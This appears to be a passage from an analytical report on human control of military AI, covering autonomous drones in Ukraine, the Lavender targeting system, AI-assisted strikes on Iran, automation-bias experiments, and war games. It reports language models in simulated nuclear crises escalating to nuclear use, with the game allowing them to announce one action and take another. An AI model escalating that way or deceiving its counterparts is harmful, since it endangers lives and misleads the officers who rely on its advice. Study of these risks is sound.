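The Christian Science Monitor published the official's figures, and DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, published the pamphlet's. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) gives the CSIS figures and adds that a crew often needs only one or two guided drones for a target that used to take eight or nine. That fits the hit rates, since a crew needs five to ten drones per hit on average at a rate of 10–20%, and fewer than two at 70–80%.

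How much the guidance helps depends on how often drones hit without it. On the CSIS figures, it makes a hit 3.5 to 8 times as likely. If ordinary drones already hit 30–50% of the time, as the official claimed, the same guided drones would be only 1.4 to 2.7 times as likely to hit. Crews may also save guided drones for particular targets, which could make the guidance look more or less effective than it is.

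A recent official trial is better evidence, because every manufacturer faced the same task. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* covers seven companies. Each company's drone had to fly 2 km, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 m away, and hit it while the pilot kept both hands off the controls. Passing required two hits in three attempts, and six companies passed.

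A system that hits half the time has a 50% chance of passing such a test, and one that hits 70% of the time has a 78% chance. If all seven systems hit only half the time, the chance of six or more passing would be about 6%. The typical system therefore probably hits more often than it misses, but three attempts per system are far too few to confirm a hit rate of 70–80%.

None of these figures measures how often the software hits the wrong target. The ministry's account of the trial mentions no decoys, civilian cars or friendly vehicles, so a drone that attacked any vehicle in sight could have passed. A higher hit rate makes attacks on the wrong target more likely to succeed, as well as attacks on the right one.

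### Drones that look for their own targets

In 2026 Ukraine began to use longer-range drones that may choose their own targets, rather than attack one a pilot has marked. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates their first relentless attacks on Russian supply convoys to the spring. The best-known model is the Hornet, made by Perennial Autonomy, which former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded under another name.

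An unnamed defence source quoted in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) said that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets against targets inside Russia in three months, or about 110 a day, and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance. The number seems plausible for a weapon that appears so often in accounts of the war, but nobody has independently confirmed it.

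It is less clear what the operator still decides. Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes, told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area over 100 miles away and let AI direct them to military targets "as they find them" (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). If he is right, a Hornet used this way is an autonomous weapon, because the operator chooses the area but not the individual target. The operator also sets other parameters before launch, according to a Financial Times report summarised by the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026).

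The Ukrainian defence ministry insists that a human operator makes the final decision on both the target and the strike. This can't be true of a drone that first finds its target after losing its link to the operator, unless the ministry counts the operator's choice of area and target type as the final decision. The ministry may also be describing most Ukrainian drones and leaving out a few. CSIS concluded that no system in Ukraine found, selected and engaged targets entirely by itself, but it did its interviews before Hornets were common.

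So the same official sentence can cover human approval in Bober's case and limits on use in the Hornet's. The limits may still be good. Restricting the software to tanks in an area where only soldiers drive leaves little room for a mistake. Restricting it to "vans" on a long supply road is much riskier, because soldiers and civilians drive the same vans and a camera can't show who owns one. At an illustrative 150 km/h, a Hornet needs more than an hour to fly 160 km, and a civilian convoy could enter the area in that time. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that an error on a 200 km flight could endanger civilians or a country's own troops.

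Ukraine's reason to leave out the operator here is mostly the lack of a link rather than a lack of time. A Hornet can usually wait for an answer if the link holds, so armed forces could restore some human approval by paying for better links, without requiring faster reactions. But when a gun is about to fire on Ukrainian troops, they can't wait for an answer. According to InternetUA's summary, the time from spotting an object to a possible attack was about 20 minutes early in the war, while modern systems can complete some of the stages in under two minutes or even seconds.

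Some of the pressure to automate comes from a shortage of operators. A manager at Frontline Robotics, a Ukrainian manufacturer, recalled soldiers asking how one person could control several robots, according to the Ukrainian magazine Focus (2026). If one operator supervised ten drones that all reached their targets within the same minute, the operator would have six seconds for each, less than the eleven seconds in the missile example. The shortage of time would result from the commander's decision to assign ten drones to one person, not from an incoming missile.

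### The race argument at the front

In an interview reported by UNIAN (2026), Yevhen Dykyi, a former company commander in Ukraine's Aidar battalion, said he expected both Ukraine and Russia to let machines choose whom to kill. He argued that Ukraine would certainly use such weapons because Russia certainly would, which is the reasoning of a prisoner's dilemma. He also claimed that both sides already had systems nearly ready but were holding them back until they could be sure the machines wouldn't attack their own troops.

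Dykyi is a named commentator, not an official, and he offered no documents. But his account fits both Horowitz's view that armed forces dislike unreliable weapons and the fear that rivalry will overcome their caution. It also suggests that this caution protects soldiers more than civilians. A developer who has trained a drone to spare friendly tanks has solved the problem that delayed the drone, even if it still can't tell a military van from a civilian one.

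Less is known about Russia. Reuters reported that it has deployed drones that keep flying to a locked target without a communications link, and an arms-investigation firm found AI-enhanced weapons among downed Russian drones, according to the New York Times text in the AI Incident Database. Rostec, the Russian state arms company, announced serial production of a camera system for strike drones that detects targets with a neural network. The Russian magazine Expert (2026) repeats this manufacturer's claim but gives no figures for the system's use. No public source shows what a Russian operator must check before releasing a drone.

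### Lavender and the Gospel

The Israeli military's reported targeting systems in Gaza are decision-support systems, so a person has to approve what they propose. According to Common Dreams, the Gospel proposes buildings and Lavender proposes people. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until 2023, said that a system like the Gospel produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 war in Gaza, where people had once produced 50 a year. At that rate, the same number of reviewers would have about 1/730 as much time for each target.

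Yuval Abraham, an Israeli journalist, described Lavender in April 2024 in the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, it worked roughly like this:

1. Engineers gave the software data on known militants, and the data also included some civil defence workers.
2. The software looked for people with similar features and gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100.
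3. People with high scores became potential targets, as many as 37,000 at one point.
4. An officer looked at each name before authorising a bombing.

One officer said that the final check took about 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, and described his role as a "rubber stamp". The army did not require officers to check why the machine had picked someone or to look at the underlying intelligence, according to the extract in Longreads (2024). Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza* reports that the army allowed this even though it knew that the machine made errors in about 10% of cases.

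An error rate of 10% on a list of 37,000 names would mean that about 3,700 people were listed by mistake. Checking that the target is a man would catch women whom the machine had marked, but not a male civil defence worker. Twenty seconds might be enough for a reviewer who knew what to look for and had the evidence on the screen, but on this account the officers' check had little to do with the machine's most likely mistake.

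The Israeli military denied the central claim. It told the Guardian that it doesn't use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one, and that the system in question is a database for cross-checking intelligence. In a statement quoted in The Conversation, it said analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the legal definitions.

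That statement describes what analysts must do, while the officers described what they did, so both accounts could be accurate. The denial that AI identifies people is harder to reconcile with a score from 1 to 100, although that may depend on what the military counts as identifying. Fortune (2024) could not verify the anonymous officers' claims. The officers had direct knowledge and some spoke against their own interest, which makes them more credible than most anonymous sources. But six people's accounts can't establish how thousands of approvals were usually made, and a later stage may have caught some of the errors. Another anonymous Israeli intelligence source told Middle East Eye in 2023 that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

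If the officers are right, Lavender is a clear case of hollowing out. The person reviewing the names would have kept the power to approve them, but with almost no time and without independent information, and would have missed the errors that mattered. To confirm this, outsiders would need records of when the officers approved names, what was on their screens, and how many names they refused. The Israeli military has not published these records.

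### Where the thousand targets in Iran came from

A widely repeated claim about the 2026 war is that American forces used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The claim comes from an early March Washington Post article, which The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) reproduces in part. The Post reported that the military used its most advanced AI to strike 1,000 targets in that time. The AI was the Maven Smart System, a platform built by the data company Palantir, with Claude embedded in it. Three people familiar with the system said it helped with real-time targeting and prioritizing targets.

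According to the Post's sources, cited in TASS's *US uses AI to identify targets in preparation for operation against Iran*, Maven proposed "hundreds" of targets, with coordinates, while the military was preparing the operation. The popular version confuses these proposals with the 1,000 targets struck and compresses weeks of work into a single day.

The number of strikes is an official figure from US Central Command, but reports differ on whose strikes it counts. NTD's *US Strikes More Than 1,000 Targets in Iran on First Day* (2026) attributes them to American and Israeli forces together, while The Washington Times (2026) attributes them to American forces alone.

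Claude's share of the work is even less clear. Maven draws on satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence, and other software may have found the objects in the images. The Post's sources said that Maven and Claude together sped up the campaign. None of them is known to have explained publicly which proposals depended on Claude, or how many of the buildings and launchers hit that day were already on American lists. A former senior defence official pointed out to the Post that the United States had planned for a war with Iran for decades.

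### How long could people look at each target?

If k teams share n targets over a period T, and each target needs one review, the time available for each is

t = k × T/n.

A single team reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours without breaks has about 86 seconds for each. Twenty teams dividing the work have about 29 minutes for each target. If the reviews are spread over the 30 days before the attack, the teams have 30 times as long.

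| | One team | 20 teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 targets, reviewed within 24 hours | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
| 1,000 targets, reviewed over 30 days | 43 minutes | 14 hours |

The tempo of the strikes therefore doesn't determine how carefully people can check them. American and Israeli planners spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites before the war, according to the Israeli military. Dan Caine, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the opening strikes followed months of preparation. Most reviewers probably had much more than 86 seconds for a typical target, though not necessarily for targets that planners added late.

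More teams don't help if one person has to approve all their work. A former official told the Post that targets normally go through nomination and a legal review before a commander, usually a three-star officer, approves them. If a single commander had to sign 1,000 approvals in a 16-hour day, he or she would have less than a minute for each. An armed force can avoid this by getting approvals earlier or authorising more commanders, but then a less senior officer may approve a sensitive target.

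The same formula applies to Lavender. Reviewing 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, or three weeks for one officer working ten hours a day. At half an hour per name, the review would take 18,500 hours, which 50 officers working the same hours could finish in 37 days. Individual targets may have been about to move or attack, but Israel chose the length of the list. It could also have raised the score at which a person became a target, which would have shortened the list and left more time for each name.

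Skilled analysts are hard to find at short notice because they need to know the country and its armed forces, but they cost little compared with weapons. A Tomahawk cruise missile costs roughly $2 million, while half an hour of five analysts' time costs perhaps a few hundred dollars. A government that can afford to strike 1,000 targets in a day can also afford to check them, so not checking them is a choice about how to spend its money.

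There is a real military argument for a fast opening attack. Iran could have moved or fired its missile launchers, and any that survived the first day could kill people on the other side. Speed was therefore partly necessary for the strikes on launchers. That argument doesn't apply to checking buildings, because they don't move. Planners can confirm a week ahead that a building is a factory and still strike it in the first hour.

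### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile strike destroyed an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported at least 175 deaths, many of them children. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report based on more than a dozen anonymous sources, found that the building was on an American target list. One source said the military had identified it as a factory and approved it as a target. The New York Times reported that a preliminary Pentagon investigation found the United States at fault and pointed to outdated targeting data.

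The school had once been part of a naval base, but a wall had separated the two since 2015, and the school's outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017. Someone comparing the file with a recent satellite picture could have noticed that the file was out of date. Three people familiar with the vetting told the Post that older targets may not have been rechecked because the operation was so fast and large. Another thought that the volume of targets could have overwhelmed the analysts who maintain the database.

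This does not show that AI caused the strike. The former official thought the building was probably on a list long before Maven, and in March the Post could not establish whether Maven had proposed the target or who had given the final approval. If the mistake came from an old list, it could have happened without AI. But software that turns a list into strikes more quickly leaves less time for someone to notice that an entry is ten years old, unless planners add a check. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early AI work, told the Post that getting current and accurate data into the model was the biggest challenge.

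Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, gave the official position in March: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He added that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. Both statements are compatible with what happened in Minab, because a person with full authority to refuse may well have made the final decision using a file that listed a school as a factory.

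The American case is less clear than the Israeli one by the test for hollowing out. The review had several stages, lawyers took part, and much of it probably took place without time pressure. One serious error got through the review, but the public doesn't know how many others the reviewers caught, or how long they had for targets that came up during the war. American forces had struck 5,500 targets by 11 March. If the first thousand were all American, they went on to strike about 400 a day, which would give 20 teams working around the clock an average of 72 minutes per target. Actual times could vary widely, since a launcher that appears on a road may get two minutes while a bridge gets a day.

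A rule requiring someone to compare every fixed target with a recent picture before a strike would suit this kind of war. The comparison would take minutes of an analyst's time, mostly before the fighting, and would not slow a ship's crew shooting down a missile.

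## Experiments and war games: what people do when supervising fast machines

Nobody outside the Israeli and American armed forces knows how many bad targets their reviewers stopped. In a laboratory, experimenters can measure how many people notice a machine's errors, because they decide when the machine is wrong. But nobody dies when a participant makes a mistake, and most participants have been students or people answering surveys.

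### Acting on bad advice and missing a mistake

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation despite contrary evidence. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which a person acts on a machine's wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning.

An operator who has to approve each shot mainly risks an error of commission, which here means approving a shot that should have been refused. An operator with a veto has to notice the mistake and step in unprompted, which is closer to the conditions in which people make errors of omission.

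People are also bad at watching for rare events. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. A ship's crew may have to watch an automatic gun for weeks before it makes a mistake.

People can also trust a machine too little, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. It could lead a ship's crew to refuse to fire at a real missile.

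### Cadets identifying aircraft

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, report what they call the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did this task:

1. They learned to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by three features of the wings and tail, and practised five times with feedback.
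2. In each of ten rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft.
3. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave advice, which was right or wrong at random.
4. They kept their answer or changed it.

Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All 702 were 25 or younger and had some university education. The table covers the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice.

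| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not change after correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice that was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% are low partly because they are shares of all these rounds, including those in which the AI was right. The last row covers only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for differences such as practice scores, age and trust in AI. Cadets followed about one in twelve wrong recommendations, less than half the public's rate.

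Even the last row probably understates how easily wrong advice misleads people. Kahn and colleagues describe the row as covering rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but it also seems to include people whose first answer was already wrong, whom bad advice could not mislead further. If 236 cadets each did five easier rounds and got AI advice in four rounds out of nine, they would have had about 524 rounds with advice. The AI should have contradicted them in only about half of those, yet the count is 516. If first answers were right as often as during practice, wrong advice overturned about 11% of the cadets' correct answers (8.3/77) and 35% of the public's (18.2/52).

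The same problem affects the figures for people who kept their answer after correct advice. Kahn and colleagues count them as showing algorithm aversion, but many must have been right already. The experiment therefore doesn't show that soldiers refuse good advice almost half the time.

Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' education helped them, but say they can't prove it. Students were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the cadets took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar. Only 45% of the invited cadets completed it, and all of them were future officers who had not supervised a weapon.

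The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when Kahn and colleagues described the adviser as extensively tested rather than still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to them. Comparable members of the public hardly reacted to either description. This suggests that honest information about a machine's reliability, of the kind Patriot crews did not get in 2003, can help trained people supervise it.

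The experiment measured only errors of commission, in which people follow a machine's wrong advice, so it is better evidence about systems that need human approval than about those that let a human veto an attack. It also can't detect bias that comes from orders. Kahn and colleagues doubt early reports that Israeli officers using Lavender had only seconds to decide, and think it mattered more how much certainty commanders required. If commanders tell officers to accept most of a machine's proposals, even officers without automation bias will approve bad targets.

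### Nine thousand people in nine countries

The public sample came from a larger experiment that Horowitz and Kahn reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal publication 2024). They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they got advice.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most, because they would feel confident without knowing its limits. The estimated chance of changing an answer on AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with some, and 16% for those with the most. The differences are modest, and the 16% estimate is for people who were rare in the sample. Only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly.

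Participants got only 53% of the practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing, so many of them had good reason to take advice and change their answers. Horowitz and Kahn made the advice wrong at random, even when they had described the adviser as extensively tested. A participant who believed that description was sensible to follow the advice, but an operator who did the same with a faulty weapon would still fire at the wrong aircraft.

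In harder rounds, people changed their answers about three percentage points more often. The experiment can't isolate the effect of time pressure, because the harder rounds also hid more of the aircraft and always came last.

### Redirecting missiles on paper

An older experiment shows how a recommendation can speed up a decision without improving it. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested a design for the US Navy, which was developing a Tomahawk cruise missile that an operator could redirect in flight. The Navy expected to use up to 128 missiles in one strike, too many for an operator to compare by hand when a new target appeared. Cummings reported the results in 2004.

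The participants were 64 engineering students with about an hour and a half of training. Each had to circle the best missile to send to a new target on a printed table of missiles and targets. They did this once with symbols showing the computer's ranking of the candidate missiles, and once without. For half of them, the briefing included intelligence that made the computer's top recommendation wrong, because its formula could not take that intelligence into account.

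Students decided faster with the ranking. The effect was large, accounting for 37% of the variation in decision times after setting aside differences between individual students. Cummings and Guerlain don't give the average times, so it isn't clear how many seconds the ranking saved. It made no significant difference to accuracy overall, but students who received a wrong recommendation made significantly more mistakes than those who received a right one (p = 0.024).

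Cummings and Guerlain then dropped the ranking from the next version of the design. The computer would still remove missiles that lacked the fuel or the right warhead, but the operator would choose among the rest. This kept much of the time saving, because searching through 128 missiles is tedious and needs little judgement. The evidence for the change was thin, since each student made only two decisions, on paper, but it was a cautious choice for a weapon that nobody had yet used.

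Other early experiments produced much more automation bias than the one at West Point. Cummings, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, describes a 1999 study in which 39 of 40 people followed wrong computer prompts, even though the gauges in front of them contradicted the prompts. This counts people, while the cadets' 8.3% counts rounds, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The tasks also differed. The 40 people had to watch the gauges while doing a second task, and the computer told them what to do, whereas the cadets had one task and answered before seeing any advice. An operator in a busy control room who sees the machine's proposal first is more like the people in the 1999 study.

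### Better machines and less useful reviewers

A more accurate machine can make its supervisor less attentive. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

An invented example shows how this affects the value of human approval. Two machines each propose 1,000 targets. Reviewers catch half of the less accurate machine's errors but only a fifth of the more accurate one's, and they wrongly reject 2% of the good targets from each.

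| | Less accurate machine | Better machine |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets proposed | 100 | 10 |
| Wrong targets the reviewer stops | 50 | 2 |
| Wrong targets attacked | 50 | 8 |
| Good targets the reviewer rejects | 18 | about 20 |

The better machine leads to far fewer wrong attacks, but its reviewer rejects about ten good targets for every bad one. An officer looking only at these totals would want to abolish the review, which might be reasonable in missile defence but probably not for buildings, because a planner can usually strike them a day later.

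Armed forces could get real numbers for this table by repeating the cadets' experiment with trained crews at their own consoles. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) argues that automation bias and shorter decision cycles threaten human judgement even when a person is formally in the loop. The cadets' results suggest that the size of this effect depends heavily on who the person is and how the task is set up.

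### War games with people

Players in a war game can choose how much to delegate to a machine, whereas in an experiment the researcher decides what the machine does. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a game that the American research organisation RAND ran about a future crisis in East Asia. People played the governments and could set their forces to different levels of autonomy.

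Players used these settings to signal resolve, like a driver in a game of chicken who shows that he can't swerve. They handed decisions to machines under pressure, but at least partly to send this signal rather than because they had run out of time. The speed of the autonomous forces then led to escalation the players had not intended. An article from Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation adds that states in such a world will have to deter machines as well as people. A captain who holds fire to show restraint, for example, won't get the message across if the other side's software doesn't recognise it.

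One game can show that escalation of this kind is possible, but not how likely it is. Wong and colleagues recommended playing more scenarios. Game designers also decide in advance how well the machines work. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020), RAND researchers changed the rules and combat statistics of a commercial tabletop game to represent autonomous vehicles, so how well those vehicles did against remotely operated ones depended on the numbers the designers picked.

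### When language models play

Since 2024, researchers have often replaced the players in war games with language models. These simulations test the kind of advice that officers might have to review, not whether people supervise machines well. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of nuclear use. A model could still influence which options a leader sees.

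In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had national-security experts, and then language models, play a two-move game about a conflict between the United States and China. The models agreed with the experts on about half of 21 possible actions. On the rest, how aggressive the models were depended partly on whether the researchers had them act out a discussion among the players or simply state the team's actions. The models' choices also did not reflect differences in the players' backgrounds.

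Those models are now old, but the behaviour of newer ones also depends on the set-up. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports 21 simulated nuclear crises in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival states. Both sides moved at the same time and could announce one action but take another. Payne scored escalation on a scale where 125 means nuclear threats or alerts, 450 the use of tactical nuclear weapons, and 1,000 all-out nuclear war.

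In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's median peak was 175, and it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games. With a deadline, its median peak was 900, and it used them in every game. Claude's median peak was about 850 in both conditions. A deadline may therefore have a large effect on one model and almost none on another. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of other details in those scenarios.

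Two other features of the game shaped the results. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because the game randomly replaced its choice with a more extreme one to simulate accidents. No model made even a small concession, perhaps because the game always declared a winner.

Jensen and colleagues asked eight models about 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, in many versions and five times each, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, but to use them in less than 2%. Nuclear use seems far rarer here than in Payne's games, where each model used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of its games. Part of the difference is that a game gives a model many chances to escalate. A 2% chance in each of 15 turns would add up to 26% over the game. The remaining gap probably comes from facing an opponent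 who also escalates and from other differences in the set-up.

When a model was asked the same crisis question five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks once can't see this inconsistency, but asking five times would reveal it and take little extra time. Agreement would not prove that the advice was good, though. Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also chose to use nuclear weapons most often.

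The wording of a question can also change the models' advice. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, and three of the eight models then chose nuclear options significantly more often, by 4 to 8 percentage points. An officer who describes a crisis in alarming terms may get alarming advice and mistake it for independent confirmation. The study had no human answers to the same questions, so its results can't show whether people would have been calmer.

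### Remedies and the time they take

One remedy is to make people record their own judgement before they see the machine's proposal. The cadets and the public did this in the experiment, so their results may understate the bias of someone who sees the proposal first. This step took them up to 10 seconds per aircraft. The ship's operator with eleven seconds to stop a missile can't spare that long. Officers reviewing a list of names like Lavender's would have time, but they would also need evidence other than the machine's score.

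Designers can also force a delay. In a 2021 online experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, people picked ingredients to make meals healthier, with an AI's help. Some had to wait for the advice, ask for it, or give their own answer before seeing it. Taken together, these participants followed wrong advice less often than people who simply got the advice with an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, which suggests that soldiers might look for ways around them. The results may also not apply to choosing targets, which is a very different task.

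Explanations of a machine's advice don't reliably help the people supervising it. According to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. For example, a machine that marks a school as a factory may display a clear and convincing explanation based on an outdated file. Designs that made people check the advice worked better, but checking takes time and requires a second source.

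Training takes many hours beforehand but none of the time available during an attack. The evidence that it works is mixed. Cummings cites one study in which training reduced automation bias and another that conflicts with that finding, and the cadets' better results may have other causes. Training also can't fully make up for a confusing display. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes from a case study of aviation that the design of the controls contributes to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

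Making people answer for their decisions looks more promising. In a 2000 study that Cummings describes, people who had to justify their strategies and results in a computer flight simulation made fewer errors of commission and omission and performed better overall. The reduction in errors of omission is especially relevant to a veto. The participants knew in advance that they would have to explain themselves, so to get the same effect, an armed force would have to review ordinary engagements regularly instead of waiting for a disaster. The reviews could take place afterwards, so they wouldn't delay a shot.

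A second reviewer helps only with mistakes that the first reviewer could have caught but didn't. Suppose a machine proposes 100 wrong targets, and reviewers can't detect 40 of them because the file they are checking is out of date. If each reviewer independently catches half of the other 60, one reviewer leaves 70 wrong targets and two leave 55. Even ten reviewers would leave about 40. A recent satellite picture could therefore be more useful than a third reviewer. Cummings points out that adding people can also make each of them less careful, because people in a group tend to feel less responsible for the result.

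A second review of a building need not delay the attack, because two reviewers can work at the same time, but it doubles the number of analysts needed. In missile defence, a second reviewer would need to see the same track within the same eleven seconds, and the crew would need a rule for resolving disagreements.

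## Surveys: what officers and the public say they would accept

An officer may tell a researcher that a person should approve every strike and then, in a war, approve a machine's proposals after a glance. Surveys are therefore weak evidence of how people will supervise a fast machine. They are better evidence of which restraints people want and why.

### What American officers trust

In October 2023 Paul Lushenko surveyed officers studying at the US Army and Naval War Colleges (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). Most were between 36 and 55, and the US military will pick its future generals and admirals from officers like them. He asked them to imagine a large war in which the Army used "a new AI-enabled military technology against a peer adversary". He varied nine features of the technology independently and at random, including its precision, how much it did by itself and how many civilians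 it killed, so that he could estimate the effect of each. Each officer rated nine combinations of these features on a scale from strong distrust to strong trust.

| Feature of the technology | Average trust (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Person and machine share control | 0.68 |
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| Highest precision | 0.70 |
| Lowest precision offered | 0.59 |
| International regulation | 0.67 |
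| American regulation | 0.66 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0.47 |

On this scale 0.5 is neutral, so on average the officers slightly trusted even fully autonomous systems. Going from shared control to full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09, while going from almost no civilian deaths to the highest number lowered it by 0.31. The officers seem to have cared more about what a system did than about who controlled it, although full autonomy lowered trust more when the Army used the system for strikes. One officer wanted strike systems to be more than 95% accurate if no human was accountable for them. The officers also trusted manually operated systems less than shared control, so more human control did not always increase their trust.

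International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation, which suggests that these officers don't see an outside rule as a threat. But Lushenko didn't tell them what the regulation required. An officer who likes the idea of international oversight might still object to a rule that uses up eight of a ship's eleven seconds.

The officers' trust did not depend on whether China and Russia also had the technology. This may not count against the race argument, because trusting a weapon is different from wanting it. An officer can doubt that a drone works and still want it because China has one. Lushenko (2023) warns in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers can approve weapons they don't trust.

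Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, such as whether to go to war. The scenario is about Army technology in a war that has already begun, so the results are probably better evidence about weapons. He argues that senior officers apply much the same considerations at every level. Lushenko doesn't state in the main article how many officers took part, and he reports no outside funding.

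### Cadets and other soldiers

Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow also surveyed American cadets, in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024). According to Lushenko, that study likewise found that people in the military want some help from AI but don't want to leave decisions entirely to machines. It also found that they distinguish between AI on the battlefield and AI that advises leaders.

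Australian cadets were more reluctant. In a 2019 survey at the Australian Defence Force Academy, reported in *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Galliott and Wyatt asked about 800 trainees whether they would be willing to deploy in a team "involving robots to achieve a combat mission". The survey described robots with different degrees of independence. Most trainees were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy with the most independent robots, according to The Canberra Times' *The robot warriors defence trainees are unwilling to serve with*. The Australian Department of Defence funded the research.

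The cadets were asked to imagine standing next to the robot. A cadet who fears it will shoot the wrong soldier might not object to the same machine patrolling an empty sea. The answers are therefore good evidence that future officers worry about their own safety, but poor evidence of whether they would support a rule for missile defence.

Soldiers may be more opposed than civilians. Carpenter (2013), in *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons*, found stronger opposition among military personnel, veterans and military families than among the general public, and the strongest among active-duty troops. Surveys of the general public usually include few active-duty troops, so exactly where they rank is uncertain. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that armed forces want these weapons and only the public holds them back.

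### The polls that campaigners paid for

Campaigners have a legal reason to measure public opinion. The Martens Clause in the 1977 Additional Protocols refers to the "dictates of public conscience". Some read it as forbidding weapons the public finds abhorrent, though lawyers disagree about its effect.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots paid the market research company Ipsos for multi-country polls in 2018 and 2020. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) reports that in the 2020 poll, 61% of 20,505 adults in 28 countries opposed using lethal autonomous weapons in war, 21% supported it, and the rest had no opinion. Opposition was also 61% in 2018, up from 56% in a similar Ipsos poll in 2017.

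The 2018 results in Human Rights Watch's *Poll shows strong opposition to killer robots* (2019) varied widely between countries. Opposition was 78% in Türkiye, 74% in South Korea, 60% in China, 59% in Russia and 52% in the United States. The margin of error for a sample of 1,000 is 3.5 points either way, so the American figure does not establish a majority. In Israel, 41% were in favour and 41% against, and in India supporters outnumbered opponents.

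Some of these opinions don't look firm. Between January 2017 and December 2018, opposition rose by 24 points in China and fell by 10 in Russia. Human Rights Watch says the question changed slightly between those polls, while Ipsos says it was the same in all three. In any case, swings that large suggest that the samples differed or that many people had no settled view of a weapon they had hardly heard of.

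### How wording changes the answer

A more recent survey gives a much less hostile picture. In January 2026, Ipsos asked 9,000 people in nine countries how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. The Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation paid for it, and Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, analysed the answers. Here is how the two surveys described a machine that attacks by itself:

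| | Campaign's polls | Survey of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the machine does | It is "capable of independently selecting targets and attacking those targets without human intervention" | It "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention" |
| What people call it | A lethal autonomous weapons system | An AI-controlled defence system |
| Context | The United Nations is reviewing its strategic, legal and moral implications, and people choose the targets of today's drones | None |
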